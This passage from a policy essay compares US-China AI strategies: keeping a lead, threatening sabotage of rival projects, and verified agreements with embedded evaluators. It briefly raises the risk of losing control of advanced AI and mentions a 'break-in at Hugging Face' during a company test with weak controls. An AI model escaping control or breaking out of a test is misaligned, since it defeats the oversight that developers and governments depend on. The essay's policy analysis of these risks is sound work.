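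A race can also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's answer, a slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance together so that no one pulls far ahead. Independent evaluators and courts could stop the participants from using safety rules against newcomers. These protections are weakest in China and the United States, where they matter most, because China's courts do not constrain the Communist Party and an American president could claim that national security required secrecy.

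### How do the three strategies compare?

How well each strategy works depends on what the rival wants and where the danger comes from.

| Strategy | The rival is merely afraid | The rival is hostile | The main danger is an accident in one's own laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | Feeds its fear and may make it hurry | Limits the harm it can do | Provides time, if the leader uses it |
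| Threatening sabotage | A false alarm could start a conflict | Can deter it, if it believes the threat | Stops only projects that the rival notices and can reach |
| A verified agreement | Removes its main reason to race | Holds only while cheating is risky | Lets both sides slow down and compare methods |

A government rarely knows whether its rival is afraid or hostile, so it should look for measures that work in both cases. Protecting models from theft, for example, preserves a lead against a hostile state without threatening a frightened one, which can still build whatever it likes. Chip controls are more provocative because they directly limit what the other country can build. A government trying to keep a lead could protect its models without controlling chips, though it would give up some of that lead.

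A state that wants to dominate others will comply with an agreement only if cheating would leave it worse off, either because its rivals would resume development and win or because they would sabotage its project. This is the best argument for keeping a lead and the means to retaliate even while negotiating. It is also an argument against a long joint pause in which the leader lets its lead shrink.

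Beating a rival to AGI does not remove the danger of an accident at home. An undated essay from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, makes this point against racing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

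Sabotage offers little protection here either. A foreign government might stop a reckless project that it could see, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an ordinary company test that no rival had any reason to attack. Evaluators embedded in the company would have had a better chance of noticing the weak controls beforehand, and the United States could require companies to accept such evaluators without China's agreement. It would need an agreement with China if fixing a problem required a delay longer than the American lead.

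### Can governments combine them?

Most serious proposals already combine these approaches. Hendrycks and colleagues add chip security and domestic chip production to deterrence, although their chip controls are mainly meant to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead over China while developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy. They expect a longer lead to provide more time and strengthen America's position in negotiations. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they favour steps that would be useful either way.

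Some parts of these mixtures conflict. A lead large enough to make American companies comfortable may also be large enough to make China consider sabotage. Amodei supports international coordination while "holding the line on export controls", but the controls give the United States more bargaining power if China can get them lifted. Washington could, for example, license more chips for each Chinese data centre that accepted inspectors. It would lose some of its lead but learn how those chips were being used, which it does not know about smuggled ones.

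Deterrence would work better as part of an agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each side would agree to put new data centres where the other could disable them. Both governments would know in advance what would be destroyed and why, so neither would have to guess whether an attack was the start of a war. It would still be extraordinary for either government to accept this.

All of these strategies require governments to know how far AI research has been automated. A leader needs to know how long its lead will last, a state that threatens sabotage needs to recognise a rival's bid for dominance, and inspectors need a threshold to enforce. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the new US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have started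 work at Anthropic, could supply some of the information governments need. For now, their reports can reassure Americans about Anthropic but can do little to reassure Beijing, which doesn't help choose the evaluators and has none of its own inside an American company.
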